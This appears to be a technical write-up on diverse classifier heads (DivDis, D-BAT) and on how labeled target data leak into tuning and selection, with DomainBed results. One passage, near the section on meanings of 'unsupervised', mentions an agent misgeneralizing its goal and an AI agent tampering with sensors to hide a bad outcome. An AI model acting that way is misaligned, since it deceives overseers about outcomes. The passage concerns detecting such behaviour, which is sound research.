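# Hidden use of labeled target data when tuning and choosing diverse classifier heads

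## How disagreement-trained heads work and which choices they leave open

A classifier learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into classes, and it usually does well when those inputs resemble the examples. It can fail badly when they come from a different distribution, sometimes because more than one rule fits the training examples. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label all of these photographs correctly by using either the animal or the background, but the two rules would give different labels for a cow in the desert. Ordinary training tends to return the classifier that relies on the simpler feature, with no sign that another would have fit equally well.

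Disagreement-based methods try to recover both. They train several classifiers that all fit the labeled data but differ in their predictions on unlabeled data from the new distribution, so that someone can then pick the right one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the cow and camel example and a method called DivDis. At about the same time, *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). Labels from the new distribution are often expensive, and these methods appeal in large part because they seem to need few or none. But someone has to choose their settings, and researchers have often done so by checking accuracy on labeled data from that distribution.

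### Source data, target data and groups

The labeled photographs are the *source data*. *Target data* come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used, and practitioners often have the target inputs long before anyone labels them. *Target labels* are correct labels for target data, whether people use them to train, tune, decide when to stop training, or choose between finished models. A *head* is one of several classifiers trained on the same task, either a last layer on a shared network or a separate network.

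The cows and camels are a case of *complete spurious correlation*: an unintended feature, the background, predicts every source label. In an *incomplete* spurious correlation some source examples break the pattern. The usual test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the counts. (The appendix of the DivDis paper attaches the same training counts to the wrong groups.)

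| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5%, break the pattern, so a classifier that ignored the bird would still get 95% of them right. Because average accuracy hides this kind of failure, Sagawa and colleagues split the data into groups, one for each combination of class and unintended feature, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group. Their ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Computing worst-group accuracy requires a *group annotation* for each image, a label for the background as well as the bird. Some methods also train on these annotations, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) treats one such method as an oracle, an upper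 bound on how well methods without the annotations can perform.

Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by dropping the 240 exceptions from the source data. They used the original validation images, without labels, as target data. A bird classifier and a background classifier are now both right on every source image, whether training or held out, so source images can't be used to tell them apart. Only the target data contain images on which the two differ. The share of such images is the *mix rate*, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that at least two candidate concepts give a target input different labels. For the validation images above, it is (466 + 133) / 1,199, or 0.50.

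The original papers use other terms. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious ratio" for the share of inputs on which an unintended concept and the intended one agree. With two concepts, this is one minus the mix rate. Lee and colleagues' "mix ratio" describes the source data instead, and is zero when the correlation in that data is complete.

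### The DivDis objective

DivDis uses one shared network with a small classifier on top for each head, and trains all the heads at once. Every step draws a batch of labeled source examples and a batch of unlabeled target inputs, and lowers this loss:

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ1 Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ2 Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

CE is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, of head fᵢ on the source labels. It keeps every head accurate on the source data.

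MI is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on target inputs, that is, how much the answer of one head reveals about the answer of the other. If P(a, b) is the probability that one head answers a while the other answers b, and P₁(a) and P₂(b) are the separate probabilities, then

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log[ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) · P₂(b)) ]

over all pairs of answers. It is zero when the heads are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues had a reason for not simply pushing the heads to disagree: a head and its exact opposite disagree on every target input, yet both rely on the same feature. Mutual information is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads.

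The last term discourages heads from becoming independent by giving every input the same answer. A head that answers "cow" to every target photograph, for example, shares no information with any other head. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the overall proportions of a head's answers on the target batch, p(ŷᵢ), are from an assumed label distribution, p(y). Lee and colleagues suggest using the source proportions for p(y) if the target proportions are likely to be similar. They call the term optional; on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% with it and 77.5% without it. The term is also a minor way for target labels to enter training, since anyone who estimates p(y) from labeled target data has used them.

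DivDis then chooses a head in a second stage. By default, it finds the target inputs on which the heads differ most, obtains correct labels for them (16 in most of the experiments), and keeps the head with the most correct answers. Lee and colleagues say openly that this stage uses information the training stage did not have.

### The D-BAT objective

D-BAT trains separate networks, one after another. The first, h₁, gets ordinary training on the source data. It then stays fixed while the second, h₂, trains on

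CE(h₂) + α · (average of A(x) over target inputs x)

where, for two classes, the agreement term is

A(x) = −log[ p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow) ]

and p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the two heads give for x. The bracket holds the probability that the heads would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A(x) is close to zero when they confidently differ and grows without limit as they confidently agree. A third head would face both earlier ones, with the agreement averaged over them. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the predicted class of one head and lumps all the others together as "not that class".

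Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst-case argument. Nobody knows the correct labeling of the target data, but they assume that some function is right on both source and target. Because that function fits the source data, the target error of h₁ can be no larger than its greatest disagreement, on target inputs, with any function that fits the source data. Training h₂ to fit the source data while disagreeing with h₁ is a search for the function that disagrees most, with α turning the strict requirement to fit the source data into a trade-off between fit and disagreement.

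The order of training matters too. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both networks together, training was unstable, tended to produce more complicated classifiers, and could lose the simple one that ordinary training finds. They wanted to keep the simple classifier because the feature it uses may turn out to be the right one. Daniels and colleagues point out that training the heads sequentially has a weakness when neither feature is much simpler than the other. The first head may then learn a blend of the two features, and the second is trained to disagree with that blend.

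### Both terms on four photographs

This example uses four target photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The mix rate is 0.5. Head 1 classifies by background. Every head gives probability 0.9 to the class it favors and 0.1 to the other, p(y) is half cows and half camels, and logarithms are natural. The table compares four candidates for head 2.

| Head 2 | Its answers, in the order above | Mutual information | Penalty towards p(y) | D-BAT agreement |
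|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | cow, cow, camel, camel | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Copies head 1 | cow, camel, cow, camel | 0.22 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Reverses head 1 | camel, cow, camel, cow | 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always "cow" | cow, cow, cow, cow | 0 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

For the animal head, each of the four pairs of answers has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 · 1/2, so every logarithm in the mutual information is zero. For the copy, the pairs "cow, cow" and "camel, camel" have probability 0.41 each and the mixed pairs 0.09 each, so the mutual information is 0.22. The agreement term A is computed for each photograph and then averaged. Where the heads favor the same class, the bracket is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18 and A is 1.71. Where they favor different classes, the bracket is 0.82 and A is 0.20. The animal head favors the same class as the first head on half the photographs and a different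 class on the other half, so its average A is 0.96.

The DivDis objective is lowest for the animal head, and its p(y) penalty rules out the constant head. The D-BAT term is lowest for the reversed head, which calls a cow on grass a camel. The source loss penalizes this head because the source data contain many cows on grass labeled "cow". That protection fails if the network can tell target photographs from source photographs by some incidental feature, since it can then fit the source labels and reverse its answers on the target photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as a limitation of D-BAT.

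If the target data is instead two cows on sand and two camels on grass (a mix rate of 1), the animal head differs from the background head on every example. Its agreement falls to 0.20, the best value in the table, but its mutual information rises to 0.22, the worst. A head that called one of the cows on sand a cow and the other a camel would score better under DivDis, even though it matches neither concept. Daniels and colleagues prove the general result for two concepts: the true pair minimizes the DivDis term only at the mix rate that independence implies (0.5 for balanced classes), and the D-BAT term only at a mix rate of 1.

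This largely settles a dispute between the original papers. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, and they give an example in which it selects a diagonal boundary between two classes of points when the correct boundary is vertical. Their target points all lie in the two quadrants where the horizontal and vertical classifiers disagree. In the toy task of Lee and colleagues, the target points fill all four quadrants, and independence selects the right pair of classifiers. Each term suits the target data on which its inventors demonstrated it. Waterbirds-CC suits DivDis because each kind of bird in the validation images appears on land and on water about equally often, so bird and background are independent. A second objection from Pagliardini and colleagues holds regardless of the mix rate. Mutual information needs a large batch for a good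 estimate, and on a single photograph the DivDis estimate is always zero, whatever the heads predict.

### What the objectives leave open

Training requires several decisions that neither formula makes.

The *diversity weight* is λ1 in DivDis and α in D-BAT. If it is too low, the heads come out nearly the same, and if it is too high, they differ by making mistakes. There is no standard value. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001 in their experiments. They explain that large networks can more easily disagree without using a new feature, and that strong disagreement does harm when the target data resemble the source data, because the first head is then mostly right. Lee and colleagues used a λ1 of 10 for most image tasks and 1,000 for a text task. The effect of a given λ1 also depends on whether one follows the formula or the code. The formula above, read literally,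 counts each pair of heads twice, while the code printed in the DivDis paper divides the sum over pairs by the square of the number of heads. With two heads, the code gives a diversity term one eighth as large, and the ratio changes as heads are added.

Another choice is the *stopping time*. On a two-dimensional toy task, Lee and colleagues observed that the cross-entropy fell first while the mutual information rose. The two heads represented much the same function until about step 100 and separated only afterwards, so stopping at that point would have produced two near-copies. The DivDis algorithm trains until convergence, and the D-BAT algorithm takes the number of steps as an input.

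The *number of heads* depends on how many features could explain the labels, which the user generally does not know. Both papers use two heads in most experiments.

Finally, someone has to choose which head to use, the *final head*. Under complete correlation, all the heads fit the source data about equally well, so the final head can't be chosen by source accuracy. D-BAT can also average its heads, which avoids the choice but mixes right answers with wrong ones.

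The network must also be chosen, and a poor choice can lower accuracy considerably. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with different architectures and forms of pretraining on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of everyday objects. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points, no network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark did not reliably predict which network would do well. They ranked the networks by test accuracy, which requires target labels.

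### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

A claim that one of these methods is unsupervised, or needs only unlabeled target data, can mean at least three things.

*Label-free training* means that no target label enters the training loss. D-BAT and the first stage of DivDis both train this way. Benoit and colleagues write that such methods "only rely on additional unlabeled data", which is true of their training. But in Benoit and colleagues' experiments, an oracle with access to the correct answers picks the better head.

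*Label-free selection* is a stricter standard under which nobody uses target labels to choose the hyperparameters, the training checkpoint or the final model. A method can meet this standard in part. Daniels and colleagues tune the weight and stopping point of their method, ACE, without target labels, and describe its model selection as unsupervised. They then use labeled test data to match heads to concepts. This matching is a fair way to measure whether the heads have learned both concepts, but a user who needs only the bird classifier still has to find out which head it is.

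*Label-free throughout* means that target labels influenced no decision, even indirectly, before they were used to score the finished model. Pagliardini and colleagues chose an α of 0.0001 for Waterbirds based on accuracy on a labeled validation split from the target distribution. Anyone who reuses that value in a new Waterbirds experiment benefits from those labels, even without accessing them. The same is true of anyone who adopts a network because earlier papers found that it works well on the benchmark.

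For sorting birds, the difference is mostly in effort, since a person can label a few dozen photographs in minutes. It matters more for a system meant to notice that its training labels are ambiguous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a toy example of an agent trained to collect a coin that usually lies at the end of a game level. When the designers move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had coincided in training, as cow and grass do. Disagreeing heads might expose this kind of ambiguity before deployment, and Daniels and colleagues have such a use in mind. In one of their test problems, the task is to tell whether an outcome is really good or an AI agent has tampered with the sensors that report on it.

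A developer who already suspects that the coin's position is a problem can move the coin, label a few levels and tune the diversity weight on them. But those labels show which meaning is intended, when the heads were supposed to reveal that there were two. A developer who hasn't thought of the second meaning has no reason to collect examples that separate it from the first. And where an agent may have hidden a bad outcome, developers may be unable to get correct labels. A method that works only after tuning on target labels has not been shown to work in either situation.

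## Deciding which data may be used: lessons from domain generalization

Researchers in *domain generalization* ran into the same problem before DivDis and D-BAT appeared. They train a classifier on labeled data from several distributions, called domains, and want it to work in a new domain from which they have no data. By 2020 they had published more than thirty algorithms. Some papers chose their settings by unstudied heuristics, and others did not explain their choices. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that researchers might have used the test data to choose some of these settings, and that readers could mistake better tuning for a better algorithm. They compared the algorithms again under equal conditions and made the method of choosing a model part of the experiment.

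### The DomainBed experiment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's (2021) software, DomainBed, includes seven image datasets. PACS has seven classes of object, shown in art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Terra Incognita has camera-trap photographs of wild animals at four locations. In each experiment they kept one domain, such as sketches or a single location, for testing and trained on the others. They compared nine algorithms in the 2020 version of their paper, and in the published version they compared fourteen and trained 58,000 models. One of the algorithms is ordinary training on the pooled source data, called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Many of the others add a term to the loss that encourages some kind of consistency between domains.

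For every algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained a model with each, and then picked one of the 20. They did the picking in three ways:

- *Training-domain validation* takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains each combination several times, each time without one of the training domains, and measures accuracy on the missing one. The combination with the best average gets a final training run on all the training domains. The assumption here is that training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
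- *Test-domain validation*, or the oracle, takes the model with the highest accuracy on labeled held-out examples from the test domain.

They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include the luck of the search.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the oracle as a valid way to run a benchmark, and they restricted its use. They allowed one query for each of 20 hyperparameter combinations, always at the last checkpoint, which rules out early stopping. They also tried limiting the number of labeled test-domain examples instead of the number of queries, but the results varied too much to be useful.

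The table gives accuracies from the 2021 version. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average under all three rules. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | CORAL, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
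|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. That is true under training-domain validation and under the oracle. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads by 1.8 points, although the paper reports that no improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. The averages don't show gains that appear only under the oracle, because the oracle raised ordinary training by about as much as it raised CORAL. The exception is Colored MNIST, the dataset that most resembles the problem disagreement-based methods are meant to solve.

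### What the oracle found on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two classes, each digit colored red or blue. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Color predicts it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. In the remaining domain the relationship is reversed, and the same color rule is right only 10% of the time. The 2020 version gives these accuracies for each test domain:

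| Algorithm and selection rule | Color right 90% of the time | Color right 80% of the time | Color right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, training-domain | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
| IRM, training-domain | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary training, leave-one-domain-out | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary training, oracle | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
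| IRM, oracle | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

In the last column, the reversed domain is the test domain. A classifier that uses color gets about 85% on the two training domains, and one that uses shape gets 75%, so training-domain validation selects the color classifier. Leave-one-domain-out does too, because color also predicts the label when a classifier is trained on one training domain and validated on the other. The classifier that both rules select is wrong nine times out of ten on the test domain. Yet one of the 20 IRM models mostly used shape, and the oracle selected it.

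Leave-one-domain-out also does badly in the other two columns, for a different reason. There the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, so a model trained on either of them alone learns a color rule that fails on the other, and scores between 10% and 20%. A hyperparameter combination whose model learns nothing scores 50%, so the method selects it, which is probably why so many of the results are close to 50%.

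Two results seem to show gains without the oracle. The first, in the 2021 version, is for ARM, an algorithm that gives the classifier a summary of the inputs from each domain. Under training-domain validation, ARM reached 56.2% on Colored MNIST, against 51.5% for ordinary training. But it scored 10.2% in the reversed domain, and its gain came mostly from the 90% domain, where it scored 82.0%. Shape alone can't do better than 75%, so ARM must have been using color. The second result is for IRM under leave-one-domain-out, which scored 23.1% in the reversed domain with a standard error of 10.7. Those figures fit two runs at about 10% and one at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In the reversed domain, then, only the oracle results are evidence of a real advantage over ordinary training.

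### What Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend

They argue that any way of selecting a model relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and that different algorithms rely on different assumptions. They therefore recommend, first, that whoever proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its settings, and they consider the algorithm incomplete until then. They also ask researchers to label oracle results as such, to limit access to the test domain, and never to compare an algorithm tuned with the oracle to a baseline tuned without it. The reversed domain shows why such comparisons mislead, because IRM with the oracle beats ordinary training without it by 55 points, but by only 35 when ordinary training also uses the oracle.

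The DomainBed paper notes that most of the algorithms it tests can match ordinary training because some of their settings reduce them to it, for example a weight of zero on the extra term. The same applies to the diversity weight in D-BAT and DivDis. With α at zero, D-BAT just trains two ordinary networks. If a search includes weights close to zero and uses target labels to choose among them, the tuned method can hardly do worse than ordinary training except by chance, so a small improvement is weak evidence that the disagreement term helps.

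Later papers have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, state that they have not refuted the earlier work. Part of their baseline's strength came from replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, which improved ordinary training by 3.7 points, a larger gain than the oracle gave.

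### The three rules applied to disagreement-based methods

For a disagreement-based method, training-domain validation means choosing the diversity weight, the stopping time and the head by accuracy on held-out source data. This can rule out a weight so large that the heads no longer fit the source labels. Under complete spurious correlation it can't do much more, because the bird and background classifiers are equally accurate on source data. Colored MNIST is a little worse, because source accuracy there favors the wrong feature.

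Leave-one-domain-out needs at least two labeled domains, and DivDis and D-BAT usually have one source dataset. A user could split it, say by hospital or by camera, but this only helps if the unintended feature's correlation with the label differs between the parts. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, on Colored MNIST, adding a domain in which color agreed with the label 70% of the time left accuracy in the reversed domain far below accuracy elsewhere. Adding a second domain with a reversed correlation brought the accuracies much closer together. If the unintended feature is perfectly correlated with the label in the source data, it will be perfectly correlated in every part of any split.

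Pagliardini and colleagues used oracle selection for Waterbirds when they chose α by accuracy on labeled target data. Using the correct answers to choose which head to report is also oracle selection. The second stage of DivDis uses the oracle too, through 16 target labels, but Lee and colleagues disclose this and the number of labels, much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask.

Domain generalization forbids all use of data from the test domain, including unlabeled inputs. Disagreement-based methods train on target inputs, so they fall under what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz classify as *domain adaptation*, which uses labeled source data and unlabeled target data. These methods may use target inputs but not target labels. This allows further selection rules, such as the label-free validators of domain adaptation, which score a model by its predictions on unlabeled target data. Label-free selection may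 therefore still be possible for DivDis or D-BAT, even though both source-based rules fail on Colored MNIST. That failure does mean the useful information has to come from the target inputs or from an assumption about them.

Another possibility is to tune the diversity weight on a different dataset that has target labels and reuse that value. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention this as an existing suggestion and note that it depends on how closely the datasets are related. There is reason to doubt that they will be close enough. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks for spurious correlation often differ in which methods do best, so a method can do well on one and poorly on another. If the choice of method doesn't transfer reliably, the best diversity weight may not either.

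### Group annotations used only for tuning

Research on worst-group accuracy has a similar history. Group annotations are expensive, so researchers developed methods that train without them. *Just Train Twice*, for example, needs no background labels for the training images but does need them for the validation images used to tune it. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) criticize this practice in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. They cite experiments by Asgari and colleagues in which many recent methods of this kind lost much of their robust accuracy when the annotations were unavailable for model selection, even though the methods had never used them in the training loss.

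Tsirigotis and colleagues also propose a way to do without these annotations. They first train a network on the source images with a self-supervised method, which needs no labels, then freeze it and fit a linear classifier on top to predict the class. Such a simple classifier tends to rely on the unintended feature, so they treat its prediction as a guess at the missing annotation. They use this guess both to train a second network and to compute the validation score for choosing that network's hyperparameters and stopping time.

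To train the second network, they add log p(class | guess) to its score for each class, where p comes from the source data. Suppose the guess on Waterbirds is exactly the background. Of the training images with water, 1,057 show waterbirds and 184 show landbirds, so the added term raises the "waterbird" score by ln(1,057/184), or 1.75, relative to the "landbird" score on every water image. The network no longer has to learn that water suggests a waterbird, and can improve only by learning something else, such as the look of the bird. At test time they remove the added term. On several benchmarks this matched or beat methods that used group annotations for validation.

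This is good evidence that selection without annotations can work when the source data contain exceptions. It doesn't solve the problem for Waterbirds-CC, which lacks the 184 landbirds on water. There, the background alone explains every label, so the second network has nothing left to learn. The validation score can't be computed either, because it also requires exceptions.

Group annotations are also harder to get than target labels, because someone must first have noticed that the background matters. Tsirigotis and colleagues add that annotators may be biased, that privacy may prevent the collection of sensitive attributes, and that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Tuning on worst-group accuracy in the target data uses both group annotations and target labels.

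### Whether the benchmarks contain the problem

DomainBed's comparison of selection rules is weaker evidence here because most of its datasets may not involve spurious correlation at all. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this point about every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, give a test for this problem. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on source data also have higher accuracy on target data, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. This pattern should break if models rely on a feature that helps on the source and hurts on the target. The paper derives conditions under which a shift would expose such reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show the pattern.

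Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model learned to detect the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A benchmark from a second hospital would not catch this if the tubes were just as common among sick patients there.

On DomainBed, with ordinary training, training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out by 3.4 points on average. About 2.1 of those points come from Colored MNIST, where both rules scored 10% in the reversed domain, so the lead is not evidence that training-domain validation copes better with a reversed correlation. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. In the 2021 figures for ordinary training, the oracle added 6.3 points on Colored MNIST and 6.9 on Terra Incognita, but at most 1.2 on any of the other five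 datasets. Selecting by source accuracy is reasonable for someone who expects no spurious correlation, but users of DivDis or D-BAT presumably do expect one and should pay more attention to the reversed domain of Colored MNIST than to the average.

Even when a dataset shows accuracy on the line overall, higher source accuracy can predict lower target accuracy within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target data of common benchmarks for coherent subsets with this reversed relationship, and found some that contained more than half of the target data. Because they searched for such subsets, their results don't show how large the effect typically is. For the examples in those subsets, a source-based rule would choose badly while appearing to work overall.

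*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a reliable test, which is that the unintended correlation should be reversed, or sufficiently weakened, in the target data. The benchmarks for disagreement-based methods meet this condition fairly well. In Waterbirds-CC, for example, the correlation is complete in the source data and absent in the target data. The problem with published results on Waterbirds-CC is how the methods were tuned.

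### Selection rules since DomainBed

The three rules are now standard terms, but papers still differ in which they use. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, mainly uses training-domain validation. It also reports oracle results but calls the oracle invalid for benchmarking. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) openly uses the oracle. *PEER pressure* (2025), which trains on a single source domain, as DivDis and D-BAT do, also openly uses it, following earlier work in tuning hyperparameters on the test dataset. It adds a check that selects the model using source validation images, or artificially altered versions of them, and its method still beats the baselines. This is more informative than the oracle result alone, but the check still relies on hyperparameters tuned on test data.

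Selecting checkpoints by source accuracy can sacrifice a lot of target accuracy. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared two checkpoints from each training run, the one with the best source validation accuracy and the one with the best target accuracy (the oracle). In one setting, a model was 1.03 points worse than ordinary training with source selection and 2.80 points better with oracle selection. In one set of comparisons, source selection recovered about 53% of the oracle's gain in one setting and 26% in another. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the oracle could choose from an entire run of 10,000 steps, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only the last checkpoint for a similar reason. Still, for methods whose heads may separate only late in training, the choice of checkpoint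 needs as much scrutiny as the choice of diversity weight.

Attempts to improve on source accuracy have had little success so far. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines the two source-based approaches. From 64 hyperparameter combinations, the rule keeps the 16 with the best pooled source accuracy. It then scores each by its average accuracy on left-out source domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and picks the highest. Subtracting the standard deviation favors settings that perform consistently across domains. On 14 new target domains, the rule gained 0.10 percentage points over plain source accuracy, doing better in five domains and worse in nine. The 95% interval, from −0.69 to +0.96, doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

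Zaveri developed the rule by looking at target accuracy on two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, then froze it and tested it on two others. A selection rule that uses no target labels when it is applied can still depend on them if its inventor tried several versions and kept the one with the best target accuracy. Anyone who proposes a label-free way to set the diversity weight should therefore test it on datasets that were not used to design it. Pretraining can also leak information, so *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends self-supervised pretrained weights. It also recommends evaluating each algorithm on several test domains rather than one.

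### How realistic a small labeled validation set is

One reasonable defence of oracle selection is that people who deploy a classifier can often label some of the data it will face. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede much of this, writing that the easiest option for someone who really wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labeled set of them. A few hundred labels for tuning may cost far less than a new training set, and it would be silly to refuse to collect them just to keep a method "unsupervised". On this view, D-BAT and DivDis are methods that need few target labels, which is fine as long as the papers describe them that way.

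The number of labels needed depends on which models are being compared. In the reversed domain, the IRM model chosen by the oracle got 65% right, against 10% for the one chosen by source accuracy, and a couple of dozen labels would almost always be enough to tell them apart. Smaller differences take many more labels to detect. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of an estimate from 100 labels is 4.6 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,100 labels. Comparing two models on the same examples helps, particularly if their predictions rarely differ, but choosing among 20 similar settings still takes many more labels than choosing between a bird classifier and a background classifier. This is consistent with the trouble Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had with small oracle sets. It also means that a benchmark's full validation set, such as the 1,199 labeled images in Waterbirds, is a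 poor stand-in for the "small" set a practitioner would collect.

The labeled examples also have to include some on which the two concepts differ, because otherwise they can't reveal which concept a head has learned. At a mix rate of 5%, a random sample of 16 target inputs has a 44% chance of containing none. DivDis avoids this problem by using labels only for inputs on which its heads disagree. But those inputs depend on the heads, and the heads depend on the diversity weight λ1. Trying 20 values of λ1 with 16 fresh labels for each could take up to 320 labels, even though the final model would appear to have needed only 16.

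Someone with 320 target labels could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as their reason for limiting the oracle, since unrestricted access would allow training on the test domain. Using a small validation set is therefore defensible only if the disagreement-based method makes better use of those labels than a simpler method that trains on them.

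## Checking a published result for target labels

A reader can usually work out from a paper and its appendix whether target labels influenced a result. The check has four steps:

1. *List every choice.* The diversity weight, the stopping time, the number of heads and the final head belong on the list. So do the learning rate, the network, its pretraining, the data augmentation and the set of unlabeled images on which the heads disagree.
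2. *Find the data that decided each choice.* Many papers mention only "validation accuracy". The appendix often identifies the split, and published code may settle what the text leaves open.
3. *Ask whether those data come from the test distribution.* The name of a split is a poor guide. WILDS, a collection of datasets that several of these papers use, includes both Waterbirds and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumors. The Waterbirds validation images come from the test distribution. The Camelyon17 validation images come from a hospital that supplied neither the training nor the test images.
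4. *Ask whether the authors counted the labels.* A figure such as "16 target labels" may cover the choice of head but leave out the labels that decided the diversity weight.

### D-BAT

On Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues trained a pair of networks at each of six values of α, from 1 down to 0.00001, and kept the value with the highest average validation accuracy across the pair. They also took their unlabeled images from the validation split, explaining that it has the same distribution as the target data. They therefore used the same 1,199 images without labels in the disagreement term and with labels to choose α. The first network doesn't depend on α, so apart from chance, only the second network changes the average. In effect, the search picked the α that gave the second network the best target accuracy. They then used validation accuracy to choose which of the two networks to report.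 That network had an average accuracy of 88.7% on the test images, against 86.0% for ordinary training. The selection needed class labels but no background annotations.

Target labels can affect a result even when they are used only to choose between finished networks. With six values of α and two networks, there are 12 candidates, and picking one conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. That is far too little to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. But under complete spurious correlation, the only missing information may be whether the label refers to the bird or the background, which is a single bit that a choice between two heads can supply.

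Office-Home has 65 object categories in four domains. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on Product and Clipart images and tested on Real-World images. In one version of the experiment, the networks were trained to disagree on unlabeled Real-World images. In another, they were trained to disagree on images from the remaining domain, Art, to show how D-BAT performs for a user who has no target inputs. But both versions used labeled Real-World images for validation, which such a user would not have. The search covered seven values of α, from 1 to 0.000001. D-BAT beat ordinary training by at most 0.7 percentage points, both for single networks and for averages of two, which is too little to show that the disagreement term helped.

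The Camelyon17 result is larger and easier to defend. Ordinary training reached 80.3% at the test hospital. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabeled images from that hospital, and 88.8% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital. In both cases, α was chosen using labeled images from the validation hospital, not the test hospital. This still required labels from outside the training hospitals, which a user with a single source dataset wouldn't have.

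The chosen α, 0.000001, was the smallest of the six values tried, so the best value may be smaller still. The formula for A implies that the gradient of the disagreement term with respect to a network's output score is at most α times the largest gradient of the classification loss. The classification loss shrinks as the network fits the source data, so a tiny term may still matter late in training. But a gain of 12.8 points is a lot to attribute to a weight of one millionth. Anyone relying on this result should rerun the experiment with α at zero, using the same number of tries and the same selection rule.

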